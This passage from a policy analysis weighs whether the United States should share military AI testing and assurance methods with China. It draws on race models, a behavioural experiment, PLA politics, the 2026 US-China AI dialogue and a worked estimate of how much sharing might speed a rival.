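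Whether a lagging state waits also depends on who would suffer from a failure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would harm every player equally. Because that harm appears in every player's payoff, it cancels out of the decision to deploy or wait, and even an enormous potential disaster gives no player a reason to wait. When a patrol boat fails, most of the harm usually falls on the navy that fielded it, so it doesn't cancel out. By this logic, a lagging state should be more careful with patrol boats than with software whose failure could start a nuclear war.

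### An experiment with 338 players

All these models assume that states calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han observed how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

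The player who was ahead at the end won a prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices.

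The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran because those predictions had failed. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent in one of the two full specifications (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05) and by about 27 percent in the other (p = 0.113, above the threshold). The two specifications differ only in whether they control for the player's first-round choice.

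The pattern doesn't hold throughout the game either. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated chance of choosing it again was slightly higher for those who were ahead than for those who were behind. The rules also encouraged losing players to gamble, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A lagging military has no such protection, since its weapons can fail even if it never catches up.

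The opponent's last move was a much stronger predictor. When a player in an average position had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by more than 80 percent. If states behave at all like these players, the leader's conduct may influence a laggard more than the size of the gap does. The Pentagon's 2026 instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect AI might then encourage China to take similar risks. However, the players were competing online for small sums, so their choices are weak evidence of how generals would act.

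### Three kinds of laggard

The earlier example can show what assurance knowledge does for different states. Rushing cuts the rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2L to the laggard, so it should rush if it thinks the chance of disaster, in percent, is below 0.2L. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 2 percent or 18 percent, and that assurance knowledge lets the state find out which before it decides.

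| Type of laggard | Cost of losing (disaster = 100) | Believed chance of disaster | Without testing | If tests show 2% | If tests show 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 10% on average | Waits | Fields now | Waits |
| Determined | 95 | 10% on average | Fields now | Fields now | Fields now |
| Overconfident | 30 | 2% | Fields now | Fields now | Waits |

The original argument is about a cautious state, and assurance knowledge leads such a state to field systems earlier in half of cases. With a well-tested monitor, for example, a cautious state's navy might approve a good patrol boat after little more than one month of trials instead of ten.

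Faster fielding can also mean more accidents. Suppose the cautious state learns how to cut its system's chance of disaster from 10 percent to 5 percent. It ran no risk while it waited, but now it fields the system and runs a 5 percent risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect *risk compensation*. In that paper's model, it can cancel or even reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if states weren't yet using them.

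The determined state fields its system on the same day whatever the test results, but assurance knowledge can still reduce its accidents. Suppose it has 20 patrol boats that each meet ten vessels a day and fail in one encounter in 100. The fleet has about 730 failures a year. If the navy adds a monitor that catches 90 percent of them in time, about 73 cause harm. The monitor doesn't get the first boats to sea any sooner, but the navy may expand the fleet faster if it doesn't have to stop after every collision. War can turn a cautious state into a determined one by making the consequences of losing worse.

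A state may be willing to field an untested system and still care about test results. Suppose losing would mean a 60-point loss for the state, so it accepts a risk of up to 12 percent. It would field the system untested, because the average risk is 10 percent, but would hold it back if tests showed a risk of 18 percent. Only a state that would go ahead despite the worst plausible result is truly determined. Both states would field the system untested, so an outside observer could not tell them apart unless tests went badly.

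The overconfident state tolerates little risk but doesn't realise how much it is taking. Good tests delay it if its system is less reliable than it believes. Suppose a commander is 90 percent sure that a boat fails only once in 1,000 encounters and allows a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 50. If the boat then fails twice in 100 fair trials, the commander should be about 87 percent sure that the higher failure rate is the true one.

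### Fear below, confidence above

In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. If so, autocracies might be especially likely to field risky systems. But the assumption is about the average autocracy, and authoritarian rulers also have reasons to be cautious about military AI.

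One reason a lagging state might wait is fear of losing control. Wortzel, writing in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2024), describes the PLA as struggling to balance political control with technological progress. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists political risk among the significant obstacles to using AI in command. A party that depends on its army's obedience may want proof that software can't act without a valid order, however accurate the software is. Some assurance methods could provide that proof, since testers already check whether a drone boat stays inside its permitted area. It would be much harder for these methods to show that a command assistant will never give politically unwelcome advice.

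Fear of losing control could also make a ruler want more military AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a head of state could push for military systems that put the leader's commands first.

Officers also fear blame. According to Small Wars Journal, modern command systems let Beijing see what junior PLA officers see, so the officers pass decisions up to avoid political risk. Like the purges, this fear discourages them from approving an AI weapon that might fail. The danger may be smaller than it seems, since Wuthnow (2026) concludes from officers' biographies that most of the recent purges were meant to clean up parts of the PLA prone to corruption. But an officer who approved a weapon that failed can't be sure investigators will treat the failure as an honest mistake.

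Fear can also make officers hasty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* expects the purges to encourage self-censorship and blind obedience. If the order to adopt AI comes from the top, the safest course for a frightened officer may be to field it and say nothing about its faults. FPRI warns that this habit of filtering out bad news may make Beijing overconfident about its military's readiness. Wuthnow worries that the next generation of commanders will be competent enough to make Xi confident of winning a war but too weak politically to restrain him. An article in War on the Rocks says this prediction is probably wrong because it overlooks the informal networks on which the PLA still depends.

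The PLA could therefore be a cautious laggard with one system and an overconfident one with another. A program that recognises submarines by sound but has no powerful patron might wait years for approval, and better test evidence could shorten the wait. A command assistant that Xi had personally demanded might reach headquarters within months. The same test methods could reveal its faults and delay it, but only if an officer were willing to report them.

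## How should a leading state weigh sharing when it does not know the rival's bottleneck?

American officials can't be sure whether sharing test methods with China would speed up its military AI or delay it. The question of whether to share became more pressing in 2026, when the two governments set up a dialogue on AI.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The purpose of the talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and a White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The fact sheet doesn't define an "incident", and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"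 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that what each side would tell the other is also unclear. The two sides also plan a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions sharing test methods, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea on November 10. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was not announcing an agreement.

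Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

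The public record contains a loose pledge on human control and an American wish to compare ways of testing advanced models, but no agreement to share methods for testing military AI. Civilian and military methods are hard to separate, though, because the PLA uses the commercial models DeepSeek and Qwen. A good test for whether a chatbot flatters its users would also work on a command assistant built from the same model.

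The pledge may not reduce the military value of test methods much either. In Bessent's words, no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". A commander could personally launch an attack and then leave hundreds of drones to choose their own targets. The PLA would still need evidence that the drones would choose well.

### How much does China already have?

Sharing can speed China up only if it supplies something China lacks, and much of the general knowledge is already public. Anyone can read the Pentagon's guidebooks on testing AI and autonomous systems, or Britain's policy on dependable military AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, mention two platforms for evaluating models, Inspect from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Moonshot from a Singaporean foundation. They also report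 that China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

China has relevant experience of its own. Its rocket engineers developed a strict rule for tracing faults, and some PLA buyers already ask for very low error rates and benchmark datasets. In civilian AI, 17 Chinese companies were the first to sign voluntary safety commitments drafted by a government think tank. But Chinese military writers complain of weak standards and testing. They also describe the testing system they want in some detail, so they may know roughly what to build but lack the staff, test ranges and data to build it.

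The last column of this table is a judgement about what would be hardest for China to get without help.

| Kind of assurance knowledge | What is already public | What China would probably still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Trial counts and test design | Textbooks and Pentagon guidebooks | Testers with long experience of military AI |
| Evaluation software | Inspect and Moonshot | Realistic military scenarios to run on it |
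| Runtime monitors | Research papers | A collection of real failures to test monitors on |
| Acceptance standards | General British and American policies | The error rates that other militaries accept for particular weapons |
| Testing against deception | Research on doctored inputs | Decoys that fool current military sensors |

The United States has reasons to keep most of the items in the last column secret, whatever China's bottleneck is. For example, a collection of decoys that fool American ship-recognition software would help Chinese testers, but it would also show the Chinese navy how to hide its ships from American missiles.

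### A rough estimate

A simple formula puts the uncertainties together:

expected speed-up = chance that assurance binds × months gained if it does × share of the knowledge that the rival lacks

The inputs in this example are all invented. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that assurance is the bottleneck for a Chinese system, that complete assurance knowledge would save 12 months if so, and that China lacks 40 percent of that knowledge. The expected speed-up from sharing all of it is 0.3 × 12 × 0.4, or about 1.4 months. If the chance is 80 percent and China has none of the knowledge, the expected speed-up is 0.8 × 12 × 1, or 9.6 months.

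The first result averages a 70 percent chance that sharing saves China no time and a 30 percent chance that it saves 4.8 months. That average shouldn't much reassure a leading state that could tolerate a six-week delay in its own plans but not a rival arriving five months early.

The effect of sharing also depends heavily on which knowledge the leader shares. Suppose general methods account for half of the 12 months, and specific test cases and experience account for the other half. If China already has 90 percent of the general methods but only 30 percent of the test cases and experience, it lacks 40 percent overall, as in the first estimate. Sharing only the general methods would speed China up by 0.3 × 12 × 0.05, or 0.18 months, which is less than a week. Nearly all of the 1.4 months comes from the specific test cases and experience.

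Of the three inputs, the months gained has the least evidence behind it. Public documents give some idea of what China lacks. The evidence on chips, data and purchases suggests that assurance is unlikely to be holding back Chinese language models but could more plausibly be holding back underwater drones. But nobody has published a comparison of how long similar military AI programs took with good and bad testing. The nine months that a monitor saved the patrol boat came from an invented example. The first estimate falls to about a week if the true gain is two months, and rises to more than four months if it is three years.

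The gain could be negative, because good tests delay a system that is less reliable than its owner believes. If the first estimate also includes a 20 percent chance that China is about to field such a system and that full assurance knowledge would delay it by 12 months, the expected speed-up falls from 1.4 months to about half a month.

Using the average share of missing knowledge introduces another error, in the opposite direction, because a military that is short of assurance probably also lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose China lacks 80 percent of the knowledge if assurance is its bottleneck and about 23 percent if something else is. The average is still 40 percent, but sharing saves time only in the first case, so the analyst should use 80 percent. The expected speed-up is then 0.3 × 12 × 0.8, or 2.9 months, twice the first estimate.

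American chip policy also affects the estimate. If the restrictions announced in November 2026 make chips the bottleneck for a Chinese system, assurance is less likely to be what holds it back, and the United States can share test methods at less risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to systems that need few chips, such as small drones.

### Which kinds of cooperation are least risky?

Bucknall and colleagues examine cooperation on AI safety in general, not the testing of weapons. They identify four risks for a state that cooperates with a rival:

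- The work may advance AI capabilities worldwide.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies.
- It may give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They compare four areas of cooperation against these risks. The last column below applies their reasoning to military fielding, which they don't discuss.

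| Area | Example | Their judgement | Likely effect on PLA fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power trained a model | Less challenging | Very small |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Less challenging | Very small |
| Infrastructure | Shared evaluation software or computers | More challenging | Small for software, larger for computers |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of what models can do | More challenging | Possibly large, if the tests resemble military tasks |

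They don't conclude that rivals should avoid the last two areas. Some evaluations, such as tests for biased or false content, reveal little sensitive information. But a test method can also improve performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Evaluators use the instruction to find out how much a model can do, and some developers have since built it into their systems.

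Protocols are low-risk largely because they record what both sides already know, so the share that China lacks in the formula is close to zero. The benefit must therefore come from the agreement itself. If both governments define "incident" the same way, a message on the new channel is less likely to cause confusion, even though neither has learned anything about testing. The September announcements did not define the term, so agreeing on a definition would be an obvious place to start.

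Verification has a military use that wouldn't require sharing test cases. A state could keep secret how its drones recognise targets and still try to prove that they can't leave a marked area. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors checking a claim may learn about hardware and its weaknesses. They also consider current methods of mathematical proof inadequate for language models and for complex autonomous agents that interact with people.

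### Can a safety warning speed up a rival?

The incident channel would carry warnings, not test methods, but a rival can also learn something useful from a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure alerted the people who could fix the software, but competitors also learned from it that such a model existed. Haotian Ding (2026) studies this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, using a mathematical model of two competing AI laboratories.

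In the model, one laboratory may find proof that its system has a dangerous capability. It can keep quiet or warn the public, which lets others prepare. A warning proves that the danger is real but doesn't reveal how advanced the laboratory is. Because advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, the rival uses the warning to guess how advanced the laboratory is, then decides whether to speed up its own research.

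In Ding's worked example, a laboratory with proof of danger has a 70 percent chance of being advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up if it thinks the chance is at least 60 percent. If the rival never reacted to warnings, advanced laboratories would warn as often as others, so a laboratory that warned would still have a 70 percent chance of being advanced, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always reacted, many advanced laboratories would keep quiet to protect their lead. With the moderate reward for warnings in the table below, the chance that a laboratory that warned was advanced would then be only 44 percent, and the rival wouldn't gain from speeding up. The two sides settle between these two cases, with the rival speeding up after about 61 percent of warnings.

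| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| Small | 38% | −0.039 |
| Moderate | 61% | −0.024 |
| Large | 100% | +0.077 |
| Moderate, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

Warnings can therefore spur a competitor and still make an accident less likely. Ding proves that warnings always make an accident less likely in the model when the laboratory gets no outside reward. The laboratory uses resources to verify the danger and may lose part of its lead, so it warns only if it expects the extra protection to outweigh the risk from a faster rival. With a large reward, the laboratory gains from warning even when the warning makes an accident more likely.

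For governments, such a reward might be diplomatic credit. A leader who wants a successful summit could send warnings that do more to alarm the rival than to prevent accidents. Ding's guarantee also assumes that an accident would hurt both sides. A warning about a flaw in an open model that both militaries use fits that assumption fairly well, but one about a single navy's patrol boats doesn't.

The confidential channel in the last row works because Ding's laboratory reports privately to the people who can reduce the danger, and the rival never sees the report. It is not an argument for the US-China channel, which would deliver the warning straight to the rival. Private warnings to allies or to a shared software supplier would fit the model's conclusions better.

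### Sharers and sceptics

Some people who fear strengthening China also want to exchange methods with it. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Two months later he was looking forward to exchanging best practices for testing. These positions are consistent if he thinks such practices would do little to help China catch up. That view may well be right for general methods but not for specific ones.

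Another official objection has little to do with China's bottleneck. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance". Exchanging a list of test methods wouldn't by itself commit either country to any rules, so his objection is a reason to limit the agreements the two countries make more than the information they share.

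Sceptics have a better argument, which is that sharing assurance methods could help a rival field military AI. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment. A state also can't take back the knowledge it shares. If the United States discovers that chips were China's bottleneck, it can stop selling them, and the ones already sold will age, but Chinese testers will keep what they have learned about assurance. Specialists who teach the more complex methods may also give away more than they intended, as American agencies feared after the Long March reviews.

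Advocates of sharing can answer with a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The Soviet Union had already fielded nuclear weapons without these designs.

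A sceptic could reply that a test method, unlike a lock that only prevents use, can persuade a commander to approve a weapon's use. This is a fair objection to sharing target-recognition tests, but a much weaker one to sharing ways to make a drone stop when it loses contact. Even a lock, though, might make a government willing to hand its weapons to more units.

Some advocates focus on rules for use rather than methods. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. At Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Agreeing to such rules gives a rival almost no technical help. But a promise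 to keep a human involved doesn't make the software more reliable, and the human may approve whatever it suggests.

### Pricing an accident

To choose between these positions, a leading state has to compare the time a rival might gain with the accidents that sharing might prevent. Suppose sharing would lower the chance of a dangerous accident over the next decade from 20 to 10 percent. If it speeds the rival up by 1.4 months, sharing is worthwhile if the leader would give up more than about 14 months of its lead to prevent one such accident. If it speeds the rival up by 9.6 months, that threshold rises to 96 months, or eight years. Few governments would give up that much of their lead to prevent a collision between patrol boats, but they might to prevent an accidental war.

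The speed-up and the safety benefit both depend on what the rival would have done without help, though this comparison treats them as separate. Sharing might cause more accidents if it brought a Chinese submarine detector into service sooner. If the PLA already uses a language model to draft intelligence assessments, sharing a test for invented facts can't speed up the model's deployment, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake.

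It is often easier to find out which systems a rival uses than why it hasn't fielded others. A leader unsure of the bottleneck could therefore share methods that apply mainly to systems the rival already uses, and hold back those for systems it has yet to field. Some risk would remain, because better tests might persuade the PLA to give its language models more important jobs or to check their output less, and either would make its headquarters faster. A test for invented facts would also help developers of the next command assistant.
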